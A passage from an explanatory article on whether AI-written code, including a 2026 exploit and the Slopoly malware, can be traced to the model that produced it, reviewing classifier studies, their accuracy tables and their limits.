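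The test was probably easier than a real investigation. The researchers made 4,000 programming tasks by filling in the blanks in 300 templates, such as "sort an array of {size} integers", so each template was used about 13 times. They do not report reserving any templates for the test, so the classifier may have been trained on almost the same tasks it was tested on.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Fingerprints*, kept 228 tasks entirely for testing. They collected about 92,000 solutions to programming puzzles from ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen in four languages. Two programs that solve the same puzzle have a lot in common whoever wrote them, so the researchers tried to remove what the task had determined and keep the style:

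style = embedding of the program − part explained by the task

To estimate the part of the embedding explained by the task, they trained a network to give similar results for different models' solutions to the same puzzle. On Java programs without comments, this part alone identified the model 24.9% of the time, about as often as guessing among four models. The style part identified it 93.2% of the time, but the full embedding had already reached 92.7%, so the subtraction helped only a little.

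Some of the habits are easy to see. Claude preferred long, descriptive names for variables, while ChatGPT used shorter names and fewer comments. In both studies, comments made the model much easier to identify:

| Test | Without comments | With comments |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, all four languages | 92.7% | 98.4% |
| Guo and colleagues, Python | 85.3% | 98.2% |
| Guo and colleagues, Python after training only on the other languages | 69.7% | 93.5% |
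| Bisztray and colleagues, C, with a simpler classifier | 85.5% | 92.7% |

The 2026 exploit was a fairly good candidate for this method because it was a Python script full of explanatory notes. If Bisztray and colleagues' 95.4% accuracy applied to it, and the errors were spread evenly among the other models, a result other than Gemini would lower the chance that Gemini wrote it from, say, 20% to about 1%. Google could build a better test than any outsider, because it can generate thousands of similar scripts with every version of Gemini and compare them with the exploit. It has not said that it did so.

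The published classifiers would not be enough to show that Gemini wasn't used. Guo and colleagues didn't include Gemini, so their program could never name it. Bisztray and colleagues included one version of Gemini but didn't test code from models outside their list, or code that someone had tried to disguise. A criminal can delete the comments in a few seconds, and Bisztray and colleagues cite earlier research in which deliberate edits fooled two classifiers that identify human programmers in 99% of attempts.

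Even separating AI code from human code is unreliable outside the laboratory. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that seven detectors designed for ordinary text performed poorly on code, which has stricter grammar. For *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) assembled two million samples, with code from 77 models in 11 families, including Gemini. They tested detectors on programming languages and kinds of software missing from the training data, on human code that a model had rewritten or completed, and on AI code from models trained to write like people. They judged performance "far below practical usability", particularly in these harder cases.

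Real attack code is often among the harder cases, because a criminal may write half a script, let a model finish it and then correct the result by hand. Neither "AI-generated" nor "human-written" describes such a script well. Google said that the criminals used AI to support their work, which leaves open the possibility that people wrote part of the exploit. SecurityWeek's headline omits that possibility by calling the exploit "AI-generated".

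The detectors in these studies were mostly small, specialised programs. Bisztray and colleagues did not try asking a large model who wrote the code. Desai and colleagues found that asking a large model works very well for prose, so the best models of late 2026 may recognise code better than these results suggest. An investigator would still have to measure their error rates on attack code before relying on them.

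A script's quality is also limited evidence of which model wrote it. In early 2026 IBM found malware it called Slopoly during a ransomware attack and judged it "likely AI-generated". According to CIO Dive, IBM did not know which system the hackers had used, but thought the poor code suggested "a less advanced model". That inference is weak, because a strong model can write poor code if the user gives it vague instructions or asks for something quick. Very good code is more informative, since it can rule out models that couldn't have written it, unless a skilled person improved it afterwards.
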